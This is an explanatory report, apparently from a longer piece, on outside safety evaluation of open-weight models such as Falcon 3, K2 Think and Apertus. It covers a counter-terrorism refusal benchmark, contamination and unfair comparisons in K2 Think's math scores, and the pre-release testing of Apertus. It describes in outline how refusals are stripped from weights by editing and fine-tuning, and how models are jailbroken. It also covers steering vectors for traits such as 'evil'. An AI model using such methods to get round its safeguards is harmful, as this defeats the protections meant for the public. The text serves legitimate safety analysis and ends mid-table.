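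The guardrails also covered some subjects much better than others. Models refused around 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of requests about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or buying firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about hiding activities from the authorities, planning with AI agents or running autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained their models to refuse the requests they expected.

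Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one CBRNE answer that went beyond what the public searches had found. Nine of these gave accurate instructions that someone could have followed, including detailed procedures for making explosives. These counts are more worrying than the averages because an attacker may need only one such answer.

TII's Falcon 3, listed in the benchmark as Falcon3, ranked safest together with Claude, Anthropic's closed model. MiniMax, from China, came close behind. The two models stripped of their guardrails and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Openness evidently did not determine how well a model did while its guardrails were in place. Since the smallest models in the pilot had 7 billion weights, it must have tested one of the two largest versions of Falcon 3, which have 7 and 10 billion.

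### What 92 answers per model can show

Spread over 27 models, the responses come to about 92 each. Suppose that a model had given no harmful answer in any of them. If its true probability of giving one is $p$, the probability of seeing $n$ harmless answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that is still compatible with a spotless record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 percent:

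$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For $n=92$ it gives an upper limit of about 3 percent. A model that gave no harmful answers in the pilot could still give one to three requests in a hundred, and someone who sent it a hundred such requests would very probably get at least one harmful answer. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the testers would have needed about 30,000 harmless answers from that model alone.

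The evidence on any single type of misuse is much thinner. With 26 types, each model gave only three or four answers per type, little more than one for each framing. Even if all four answers were harmless, the model's rate of harmful answers for that type could be as high as 53 percent. The ranking is also uncertain, especially in the middle. For a model that refused 57 percent of its 92 prompts, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

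These calculations also assume that the prompts were a random sample of what attackers would ask, but specialists chose them. The limit of 3 percent applies only to the types they included, and the pilot offers no evidence about the other 126. Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor. This is reasonable in that a user who rephrases a question or tries a jailbreak will get more out of a model than one who gives up after the first refusal. But it may not hold for the untested types, on which the models might do better or worse.

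### Willingness and ability

A model can do well on a test like this because it refuses to help or because it has little help to give. Let $w$ be the share of harmful requests that it answers, and $u$ the average uplift of those answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected uplift per request is then

$$h=w\,u$$

An expert model that answers 2 percent of harmful requests, with an average uplift of 0.9, would have an $h$ of 0.018. So would an ignorant model that answers 90 percent with an average uplift of 0.02, and a ranking by $h$ would place them level. If someone removed both models' refusals, raising $w$ to nearly 1, the expert model's expected uplift would rise to about 0.9 and the ignorant model's only to about 0.02.

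Removing a model's refusals takes fairly little effort. Anyone with the weights can compare the model's intermediate values on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern that accompanies a refusal, and edit the weights to suppress it. The edit sometimes makes the model slightly worse at other things. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used it to reduce the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight Meta model to about 1 percent for less than $200. The two models in the pilot that had their refusals removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

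The clearest evidence comes from a larger run of the benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism released in October 2026. It covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. According to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 in its original form and about 3 once stripped. The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, while the stripped copy answered them in detail. Every stripped model in the run failed. The score of 97 therefore gave no indication of what the same weights could do after a small alteration.

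The same rank means different things for Claude and Falcon3. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so users have to deal with its guardrails, and Anthropic can cut off those who misuse it. Anyone can remove Falcon3's guardrails, so its danger depends mainly on what it can do, and the pilot's ranking gives little information about that.

At its launch, Falcon 3 ranked above Llama 3.1 8B in ability on the leaderboard. Llama 3.1 8B gave detailed help with terrorism once its safeguards were removed, so Falcon 3 might well do the same without its own. Falcon 3 is a weak model by 2026 standards and would probably not help much with a difficult weapon. But much of what the counter-terrorism benchmark covers, such as radicalising people or raising money, does not require a very capable model.

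Tech Against Terrorism counts more than 30 public cases, linked to over 70 deaths, in which an AI tool assisted with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. In October it found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised uncensored or unprotected models. Apart from one extremist chatbot, however, it found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it had tested. Hugging Face replied that it regularly moderates content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of Tech Against Terrorism's recommendations could undermine open research. Meta pointed to its own safety evaluations and its ban on harmful uses, but neither prevents someone from removing the safeguards from a model they have already downloaded.

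The October run also had a stricter standard. A model failed if it scored below 90 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). Three in five models failed. This rule catches rare faults if there are enough prompts. With 300 prompts on such subjects, a model that gives a dangerous answer 1 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance of failing, compared with about 60 percent with 92 prompts.

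### Eighteen months after Falcon 3

TII released Falcon 3 on 17 December 2024. The pilot results appeared 561 days later, about twice as long as the bias study of GPT-SW3 took. If Falcon 3 had done badly, people would already have had the weights for a year and a half.

According to Hadley, no benchmark focused specifically on terrorism existed until his organisation built one. Access and cost had little to do with the delay, since anyone could download Falcon 3 from the start, and 92 short answers from a model of that size take very little computing. Once it had the benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism went from testing 27 models to more than 130 in about three months. It could presumably test the next Falcon in its first week, or earlier if TII followed its advice to test for terrorist misuse before release. People can find faults faster when no special benchmark is needed, as they did within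 days for K2 Think, another model from Abu Dhabi.

By July 2026 TII had also released newer models. It launched Falcon-H1 and Falcon Arabic in May 2025, according to Aletihad's *UAE unveils most advanced Arabic-language model* (2025), and two more models the following January, according to TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* (2026). The TAMM app therefore uses a newer family than the one that ranked safest. Falcon-Emirati came out 97 days after the pilot. A good result for Falcon3 does not apply to any of these models, because TII trained them differently and may have given them different guardrails.

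Language widens the gap. NVIDIA lists English, French, Spanish and Portuguese as the languages of Falcon3-7B-Instruct, so a test in English suited it reasonably well. The newer models are increasingly meant for people who write in Arabic, and a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language. Testing this would require people who know both Arabic dialects and terrorism. The Emirates surely has such people, but many probably work for the state.

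TII has made no visible use of the pilot. Its overview of the Falcon family is recent enough to include Falcon-Emirati, and it still cites Hugging Face's verification of Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba. It does not mention the counter-terrorism benchmark, although Falcon3 shared the top of the ranking with Claude.

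## K2 Think and the faults found within days

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released K2 Think on 9 September 2025 with G42, an Emirati AI company. Outsiders got past the model's guardrails within hours and showed within days that its main performance claims were unsound. This was much quicker than with Falcon 3, which had been public for a year and a half before Tech Against Terrorism published its ranking.

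### A small model said to match large ones

K2 Think has 32 billion weights and is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. MBZUAI (2025) announced that it outperformed leading reasoning models 20 times as large. Eric Xing, the university's president, said in The National's *UAE’s MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system* (2025) that it was as good as the best from OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, if not better. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, called it "a significant step". He also chairs G42, so a tester employed by the Emirati state might have found it awkward to contradict the claims.

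Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *K2-Think* that they built the model by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on a public collection of worked solutions. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The nearly 92,000 problems came from Guru, another public dataset. They also released the weights and code, but Alibaba has not published the data behind Qwen 2.5, so K2 Think was not fully open.

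The strongest evidence for the claims came from competition mathematics. Cheng and colleagues used 30 questions each from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition, and 30 from HMMT, a tournament run by Harvard and MIT. Another 173 came from Omni-MATH-HARD, the most difficult part of a collection of olympiad problems. They then divided the total number of correct answers by the total number of questions:

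$$\frac{30\,(0.908+0.812+0.738)+173\,(0.607)}{263}\approx 0.680$$

This put K2 Think at 68.0 percent, ahead of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B at 67.2 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 64.4. Because the average counts every question equally, Omni-MATH accounted for about two thirds of it. It was also the only one of the four tests on which K2 Think beat every other open-weight model in the comparison. Cheng and colleagues described Omni-MATH as "perhaps the most compelling one".

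### Test questions in the training data

The SRI Lab, a computer science group at ETH Zurich, audited these claims. It found at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH problems in K2 Think's training data, along with about 22 percent of the samples from LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

A model that has seen a question may remember the answer, or it may get the question wrong anyway. Contamination therefore leaves the true score unknown within certain limits. If $c$ is the share of questions that the model saw in training, its overall score $s$ combines its score on those questions with its score on new ones:

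$$s=c\,s_{\text{seen}}+(1-c)\,s_{\text{new}}$$

For Omni-MATH, $c$ is 87/173, or about 0.50, and $s$ is 0.607. If seeing a question gave no advantage, the model would also solve 61 percent of new problems. If it solved every problem it had seen, only about 18 of its 105 correct answers would have come from the other 86 problems, which implies a score of 21 percent on new ones. The true score on new problems is probably between 21 and 61 percent, but the published score alone is not enough to determine it. For LiveCodeBench, where K2 Think scored 64 percent, the same calculation gives a range of 54 to 64 percent.

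K2 Think's lead over GPT-OSS 120B was 0.8 percentage points, or about two questions out of 263, which is much too small to be reliable given this uncertainty. If K2 Think answered even three of the 87 overlapping problems correctly only because it had seen them, it was behind GPT-OSS 120B. Without Omni-MATH, it averaged 82 percent on the remaining 90 questions, compared with 85 for GPT-OSS 120B and 86 for DeepSeek V3.1.

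The rivals may also have seen test questions, but most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination from a model's behaviour. For example, The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* describes a study in which training methods that raised Qwen's scores on well-known mathematics tests failed on newly written ones. This is good evidence of contamination, but gathering it takes new tests and careful experiments, and a developer can dispute the interpretation.

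The SRI Lab could search K2 Think's training data directly for the test questions. Anyone with the two datasets and the test can repeat the search without running the model or having its weights. The result is a minimum, because the search can miss reworded or translated questions. The search also covers only the data that MBZUAI used to adapt Qwen, and K2 Think may have inherited further contamination from Alibaba's original training.

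The audit left some problems with the test unresolved. In January 2026, more than four months after K2 Think's release, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues presented a hand-revised version of Omni-MATH in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*. They warn that dataset and grading errors keep undermining such benchmarks. A score can therefore be wrong even when the model has never seen the questions.

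### Three attempts against one

The SRI Lab's second objection was to the comparison with rival models. Cheng and colleagues use the name K2 Think for a system of several parts. One language model first reads the question and writes a plan. The 32-billion-weight model then produces three answers, and a separate model compares them in pairs and keeps the one it rates highest. The rival models each gave a single answer without a plan.

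Extra attempts can help a great deal. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and the judge always recognises a correct answer, the chance of success with three independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^3$$

A model that solves a problem half the time would then succeed 87.5 percent of the time. The actual gains were smaller, about 3.5 to 7 percentage points, partly because judges make mistakes and partly because many problems are so easy or so hard for a model that repeated attempts change little. Gains of that size were still enough to change K2 Think's rank.

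Cheng and colleagues published the scores for the model on its own in a separate table from the comparison with rivals. These scores allow a fairer comparison with OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, a model of the same size that Nvidia had released two months earlier and that also builds on Qwen 2.5.

| Percent correct | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD | All 263 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
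| K2 Think, full system | 90.8 | 81.2 | 73.8 | 60.7 | 68.0 |
| K2 Think, model alone | 86.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 56.7 | 63.6 |
| Nemotron 32B | 87.1 | 82.7 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 65.8 |

On its own, K2 Think scores lower than Nvidia's Nemotron on all four tests, including one where half the questions were in K2 Think's training data. Most of the gaps are small, and 263 questions are too few to prove that Nemotron is better at mathematics. But the results show that the full system's advantage over Nemotron came from the planning and extra attempts, which Nemotron could also have used.

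MBZUAI could reply that evaluators should test the whole system because that is what visitors to its website get. That is reasonable, but it undermines the claim about size, because the planner and the judge are also language models and Cheng and colleagues do not give their sizes. Someone who downloads only the K2 Think weights gets the performance in the second row.

The SRI Lab also found that Cheng and colleagues had not run some rival models at their strongest settings, which made K2 Think look better. Other errors are visible in the paper itself. According to its text, K2 Think's 64 percent on LiveCodeBench significantly beats the 42 percent scored by GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller OpenAI model, but the results table gives GPT-OSS 20B 73 percent, and the 42 percent is a different model's score.

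### The jailbreak and the developers' own safety tests

The other early finding was about safety. Alex Polyakov of the security company Adversa AI got the model to produce harmful instructions on the day it came out, according to *UAE’s new K2 Think AI model jailbroken hours after release* (Çıtak, 2025).

This was a black-box test of a chat service, and Polyakov could have done the same with a closed model. It showed that someone could defeat the guardrails, which is true of most models, but not how often an attack would succeed or whether the instructions would have made anyone significantly more capable of causing harm.

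Cheng and colleagues had measured the guardrails more systematically. They drew 100 cases from each of several public safety tests and recorded the share of safe responses. K2 Think scored 0.99 on one set of harmful questions, but only 0.56 on HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, and 0.49 on physical safety. It scored 0.47 on requests for help with cyberattacks, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, given the 100 cases. Scores against different kinds of jailbreak ranged from 0.37 to 0.96.

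The developers combined these results into an overall score of 0.75, which they called "a solid baseline of safety", but acknowledged that the model needed better protection against jailbreaks and cyberattack requests. An average is a poor guide here because an attacker can choose the subject and method that work best. The results were worrying enough that a state tester might have asked for fixes before release. They also included no separate result for CBRNE weapons.

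These tests all measure guardrails, which anyone with the weights can remove. The audit of the mathematics scores may be more informative about danger, though only indirectly. If K2 Think is no more capable than Nemotron, which people could already download, its release probably added little to what an attacker could do. But skill at olympiad problems is a weak guide to skill at making weapons, and nobody outside MBZUAI is known to have tested the original K2 Think for weapons-making skill.

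The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was able to work quickly on a model it cared about. In November 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, including its cyber abilities, in the same month that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it. That model is unrelated to K2 Think despite the similar name, and outsiders had no comparable test ready for K2 Think. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, reports that hundreds of public benchmarks measure what models can do, but almost nothing systematic measures whether they are safe.

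### What the critics stood to gain

Both critics had something to gain from finding faults. ETH Zurich helped build Apertus, a rival national model released the same month. The SRI Lab also helps run MathArena, which tests models on recent mathematics competitions to avoid contamination. MathArena includes the HMMT questions that Cheng and colleagues used, and an audit that discredits an older test is good publicity for it.

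The same work gave the lab its expertise. People who maintain a contamination-free benchmark know where to look for contamination in other benchmarks and are likely to be among the first to doubt a surprising score. The lab's interests also matter less because others can check its main findings. The training data are public, and the scores for the model on its own come from MBZUAI.

Adversa AI sells security testing, and it used its post about the jailbreak to stress the importance of AI red-teaming. It therefore had a commercial reason to choose a newly famous model and to call the fault critical. Its finding is also harder to check than the SRI Lab's, since MBZUAI could change the hosted service at any time. Still, the finding is easy to believe because the model scored low against some jailbreaks in its developers' own tests.

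### K2 Think V2 and K2 Horizon

The third version of the K2 Think paper still includes the 68 percent average and the comparison of three attempts with one, and does not mention the overlap with Omni-MATH. This version may predate the audit, so it is weak evidence of how the developers reacted. In it, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they were working to make the public service safer. MBZUAI's announcements of the later models do not describe any fix to the service, and a fix would not have reached copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

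MBZUAI released a new model with 70 billion weights on 27 January 2026, 140 days after the first. *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that the team "fully decontaminated" its training problems, meaning that it removed any that came from the benchmarks it would use for evaluation. The team published the revised version of Guru, so outsiders can check this by repeating the SRI Lab's search.

V2 also no longer depends on Qwen. It builds on K2-V2, which MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) trained from scratch. *K2-V2* (2025) presents it as the strongest fully open model. Testers can therefore look for contamination in the original training, which was impossible with the first K2 Think, as well as in the later stages.

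The announcement does not name the SRI Lab, so it is unclear whether the audit prompted the team to clean the data. Other changes also address the kind of criticism the lab made. MBZUAI left some scores out of its comparison of the two versions to avoid inconsistent conditions, and it published results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. These results were good but not exceptional. V2 scored four points higher than K2-V2 on the company's general index, and its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge fell from 89 to 52 percent.

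MBZUAI again tested safety itself and reported that V2 refused 89.5 percent of requests to write code that exploits security flaws, a large improvement on the previous release. Responses were safe 98 percent of the time in a category that included violence, hate and crime, but 83 percent of the time in one that covered privacy and physical safety. MBZUAI labelled the risk in the second category "critical" and released the model the same day. A state tester with legal powers could have required an explanation before the release.

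The newest family, K2 Horizon, came out on 3 September 2026. MBZUAI (2026) describes it as the largest fully open release in history, with six models of up to 375 billion weights. Hector Liu, who directs an IFM laboratory in Silicon Valley, invited developers to "verify every claim we make along the way". According to the announcement, every model comes with its training data. But *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM's model card for a compressed version of the largest model, states that the data and training code "will be released". Until the data is released, outsiders cannot search it for test questions as the SRI Lab did with K2 Think's.

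IFM has become more careful about comparisons. For rival models, it used scores from Artificial Analysis, an outside company, where these existed, and its table shows several rivals ahead of K2 Horizon on many tests. Artificial Analysis also tested Horizon, and its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* reports a score of 31 on the general index, compared with a median of 18 for similar models.

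Horizon is also far more capable than the model the SRI Lab audited. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, K2 Think scored 10 percent and Horizon scored 32. Horizon can carry out long tasks on a computer, which a tester worried about cyberattacks would want to examine. IFM lists 18 benchmark results in the model card, none on safety, and no outside evaluation of Horizon's dangerous capabilities appears to be public.

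## Apertus 1.0 and what full openness let outsiders check

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.0 on 2 September 2025, a week before K2 Think came out. Outsiders could examine every stage of Apertus's training, whereas K2 Think's critics could search only the data its developers had used to adapt Alibaba's model.

EPFL in Lausanne, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) built Apertus 1.0 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40 percent of it not in English. According to *Apertus*, EPFL's launch announcement, CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time, and the ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, also provided funding. A few earlier models had been as open, but an expert told Swissinfo that Apertus's scale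 made it a trailblazer.

### What came with the weights

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists what the developers released. Besides the finished models, they published checkpoints (versions saved during training), the training code, the scripts that select and clean the data, and the evaluation software. They also published the classifiers that filtered out toxic text, some passages they had planted in the data for experiments, a log of the training run, and a charter of principles for the model's behaviour.

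Most of the training text comes from public collections of web pages, so outsiders mainly get instructions for rebuilding the data. They need enough storage and computing power to follow the instructions.

### Checks that need more than the weights

A tester who has the training text can look for the origin of an answer. In *Apertus tested*, Winkler asked the larger model about the German publisher heise, and it gave a wrong founding date, 1996. No one can tell from the weights alone whether the model picked up the error from a web page or made it up, but a tester with the data can search for the publisher's name near that date.

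Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, built a search engine that covers 8.6 trillion of Apertus's training tokens. It can find exact phrases or phrases whose words are separated by a few others. A match doesn't prove that the model drew on that page, and if a search finds nothing, the text could still be in the more than 40 percent of the training data that the search engine doesn't cover.

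Planted passages make it possible to test what the model has memorised. A tester who has only the weights can prompt a model with the opening of a book, but doesn't know how often the book appeared in training, if at all. The Apertus developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, between one and 128 times each. They then gave the model 500 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation $\hat y$ with the real one, $y$:

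$$R=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(y,\hat y)}{|y|}$$

Here LCS is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and $|y|$ is 500. For the 70-billion-parameter model, passages absent from its training data still scored 0.178 on average, because any two texts share some common words. Passages that appeared 128 times in the training data scored 0.188, a difference of about five tokens.

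The developers attribute this to their training method, which leaves about 2 percent of tokens out of what the model learns to predict. A calculation on the preceding 50 tokens determines which ones, so the same passage always has the same gaps, and these disrupt recitation. The method can fail when copies of a text differ slightly, because a different line break moves the gaps and the model learns from one copy what it missed in another. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all were famous texts, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, that also appear in many versions on the web. Outsiders can repeat the test, but it covers only word-for-word recall, and a model that cannot recite a chemistry textbook may still be able to explain its contents.

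The data also let website owners check whether the developers respected their opt-outs. A site can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies not to collect its pages. The developers applied the requests in force in January 2025 to pages collected as far back as 2013, which removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the multilingual text. A newspaper that opted out in 2024 can search the rebuilt data for its articles from 2015 and should find none. The owner of a small site may still find their pages there, because the developers checked only the million largest English and million largest non-English domains, and treated a missing file as permission.

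Apertus's developers replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers. An auditor could look for other personal details, such as phone numbers and home addresses.

Checkpoints show how a model changes during training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used checkpoints of the smaller Apertus model to find when traits such as "evil" and flattery take shape. At each checkpoint, they had the model write about a character with the trait and one without it, and averaged its internal values for each character. The difference between the two averages, $v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$, is a direction in the space of those values. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the values while the model writes strengthens the trait.

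The directions already existed at the earliest published checkpoint, after 1.4 percent of training, and most still worked on the finished chatbot. But directions for evil taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the finished Apertus may be easier to steer in this way than OLMo 3, a fully open American model. They could not see the traits form in Apertus because its published checkpoints start too late. In OLMo 3, the traits formed within the first 0.22 percent of training.

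Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, compared 11 checkpoints of the same model. They wanted to know whether knowledge and reasoning questions leave different traces inside a model, which a monitoring tool might use. The difference grew during training in Apertus but shrank in OLMo 3, so a monitor designed for one model might not work on the other.

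### The developers' own safety tests

Hernández-Cano and colleagues assumed that anyone with the weights could remove the model's refusals. They therefore couldn't rely on refusals to keep dangerous information from users, and wanted the model not to have that information in the first place. They did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, and left that to filters added by whoever runs it as a service.

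They tested both chat models by hand on five subjects: CBRNE weapons, military tactics, medical misinformation, claims about private individuals, and disinformation in languages with little online text. For CBRNE, they first jailbroke the models so that refusals would not hide what the models could produce. They then asked how to make weapons from household materials. The models returned fragments that included worrying ingredients, but nothing complete and specific enough to be more useful than sources people can find quickly. The testers also described procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked what would happen. In every language they tried, the models gave general safety warnings but did not identify the weapons.

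This measures uplift rather than willingness, so it is more informative for an open-weight model than the refusal tests that K2 Think's developers ran. But Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't report scores or the number of prompts, and their published examples cover only medicine and private individuals. There are good reasons to keep weapons prompts secret, but outsiders then cannot check the result, even for a model as open as this one.

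It is also unclear whether data filtering explains the result. The toxicity filter removed the worst 5 percent of documents in nine languages, but it targeted prejudice, violence and abuse, not weapons chemistry. The developers did not apply it to a large collection of educational web pages, which they considered already filtered. That collection makes up more than half of the text in the search engine and, because its pages were chosen for their educational value, presumably includes a good deal of chemistry.

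Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched for 17 chemicals associated with weapons and explosives. They found about 3 million hits in English and 1.5 million in seven other European languages. Most were for common substances, such as glycerine, that have many innocent uses, but rare terms clearly linked to chemical weapons also turned up in substantial numbers outside English. They conclude that developers need to filter data in many languages.

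The models may know little about weapons mainly because they are not very capable. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, the larger Apertus scored 30.6 percent, where guessing would give about 25. Meta's Llama 3.3, which has the same number of weights and had been public since December 2024, scored 59.6 percent. Someone looking for help with a weapon therefore had little reason to choose Apertus. If low capability is what limits the models' weapons knowledge, this protection will shrink as later versions improve, unless the developers also filter out such knowledge.

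The other manual tests revealed some problems. The models usually resisted false medical claims, but less reliably in languages with little training data. The developers decided that none of their findings justified delaying the release, and they set up a public page for reporting harmful answers. They also ran a safety benchmark in 12 languages, although the chatbot's training data covered 149.

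### Release-day results from LatticeFlow

LatticeFlow AI, a Zurich company that assesses AI systems for businesses, published *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?* on the day Apertus came out, so it may well have had the model in advance. The evaluation reports that the model rejected up to 21.2 percent of attacks on its own. The attacks were jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into the text a model processes. The company then tried about a dozen filters from other firms and developers. With suitable filters, the system rejected up to 99 percent of attacks and scored 98.4 percent on "quality of service", which measures how well ordinary queries still got through.

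The 99 percent figure is useful to a bank that wants to run a chatbot on its own servers. It is almost no help in judging the risk of misuse of the published weights, because someone who downloads Apertus to do harm can leave out the filters.

Even the lower figure depends heavily on the choice of attacks. In the developers' HarmBench test, human-written jailbreaks got harmful answers from the larger model 36 percent of the time, so about 64 percent failed. LatticeFlow AI does not say how many attacks it used, so readers cannot easily tell why its result was so much worse. The company suggests this was partly because the developers had concentrated on cleaning the data rather than on training the model to refuse. That is plausible, but the number of attacks a model rejects cannot show whether it lacks dangerous knowledge.

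LatticeFlow AI called its evaluation the first independent one of the model. But the company is a spin-off of ETH Zurich, and one of its founders, the ETH professor Andreas Krause, is listed among the advisers in the Apertus technical report. The evaluation mentions neither connection, and it ends by inviting companies to get in touch about using open models securely. Its method, AI Insights, is a service that the company sells and advertises, in *LatticeFlow Launches AI Insights*, as independent evidence for business leaders.

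Three weeks later, the company reported much the same pattern for other open models. In LatticeFlow AI's *Open GenAI Models Proven Secure for Enterprise Adoption, New Evaluation Shows* (2025), security scores rose from 1.8 to 99.6 percent once the testers added guardrails. The company helps customers make this kind of improvement, so the results advertise its services, though both scores may be accurate.

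LatticeFlow AI also looked at the European Union's AI Act, and found that Apertus met its duties by publishing a summary of its training data and a copyright policy. The Act places heavier duties on models trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Outsiders can check that Apertus falls below this limit, because a common rule of thumb estimates the calculations $C$ from the number of weights $N$ and training tokens $D$:

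$$C\approx 6ND=6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.5\times10^{13})\approx 6.3\times10^{24}$$

Apertus was below the limit above which the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act therefore did not require a dangerous-capability evaluation, and a company that tested for compliance had no reason to run one.

### Languages and personal data

Winkler, a professor in Nuremberg, tried the larger model for the news site heise online. He found its French explanation of a search algorithm excellent, and it also answered in Friulian, a language of north-eastern Italy. It kept repeating itself in Ladin, which is spoken in the Dolomites. It failed to interpret a simple question in Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages, but did well translating a German publisher's profile into the language.

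Winkler used only a handful of prompts, but they add something to the developers' evaluation. The developers had tested Romansh through translation, where Apertus beat Llama 3.3, but a translation score doesn't necessarily show whether a model has trouble holding a conversation. Winkler also asked how many times the letter "e" occurs in "strawberry", and the model wrongly answered two. None of the prompts he published concerned safety.

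*Swiss PII Detection* (2026), written by the makers of a security tool for Swiss organisations and published 184 days after the release, compared how well the smaller Apertus and Llama 3.1 8B spot Swiss personal data. Companies may want to remove such data from a text before sending it to a language model.

### Who used the extra material

| Study | Time after release | Material beyond the finished model | Connection with the developers |
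|---|---|---|---|
| LatticeFlow AI | Same day | Documentation, for the legal assessment | ETH Zurich spin-off; a founder advised the project |
| Altemir Mariñas and colleagues | 1 month | Training data | Contributors to Apertus |
| *Swiss PII Detection* | 6 months | None | None apparent |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | 8 months | Checkpoints | Work at EPFL, but not on Apertus |
| Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad | 13 months | Checkpoints | One works at EPFL; the other is independent |

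Winkler, who has no apparent connection with the developers either, also used only the finished model. Full openness gave everyone the same rights, but in these cases the data and checkpoints were used mostly by people at the institutions that had produced them. For the data, one reason is probably the amount of computing needed. Building the search engine took 7,741 hours of computing on nodes with four processors each. That is less than 0.1 percent of what it took to train Apertus, but Altemir Mariñas and colleagues used the same supercomputer. Once such an index exists, searching it takes far less computing, so public access to it might help outsiders more than another release of raw data.

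Outsiders and people close to the project thus examined the training data, small languages, legal compliance and jailbreaks. Businesses need answers to several of these questions, and researchers already have the skills to study the others. No outsider appears to have published a test of whether Apertus 1.0 could help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, and the counter-terrorism pilot that ranked Falcon3 included no Swiss model. There also seems to be no published test of how dangerous Apertus becomes after fine-tuning on the kind of material its developers hoped to keep out, which would be the most direct challenge to their approach.

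The work on chemical terms came closest to state testing, because armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office, paid for part of this research into the model's risks. But the research counted words in the training data, and only testing the model can show what it learned from that data.

Xu and colleagues built Apertus 1.5 by training the 1.0 checkpoints further, so any dangerous knowledge in the 1.0 models may have carried over.

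## Apertus 1.5 and the outside testers admitted before release

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). Before the release, they let a security company and two federal laboratories, one of which specialises in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, examine the model for dangers. The testers AI Sweden invited for GPT-SW3 mostly knew about language. No outsider is known to have tested Falcon or K2 Think for weapons risks before release.

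The public found out about these testers late. The release announcement doesn't mention them, and neither does the model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, as it stood six days after the release. In the card, Swiss AI promised a technical report within weeks. Xu and colleagues published it in October, more than two months after the weights became available to download.

The new models continue the training of Apertus 1.0, with 2 trillion more tokens for the 70-billion-weight model and 4 trillion more for the smaller one. They can interpret images and audio, reason step by step before answering, and make better use of outside software. All of this could help an attacker too. The larger model has now seen 17 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for computing gives

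$$C\approx 6\times(7\times10^{10})\times(1.7\times10^{13})\approx 7.1\times10^{24}$$

This is still below the AI Act's $10^{25}$ threshold for systemic risk, so the developers seem to have arranged the tests without being legally required to.

### Benchmarks

As with Apertus 1.0, the developers wanted to know what the models could do without their refusals. Xu and colleagues also thought that a single harm that is both likely and severe should be enough to stop a release, and that good safety results should not make up for bad ones as they do in a performance benchmark. K2 Think's developers, by contrast, had averaged their safety results into one score.

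The developers began with standard benchmarks, including HarmBench, which is a collection of harmful requests, and WMDP, which is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

| Percent | Apertus 1.5 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
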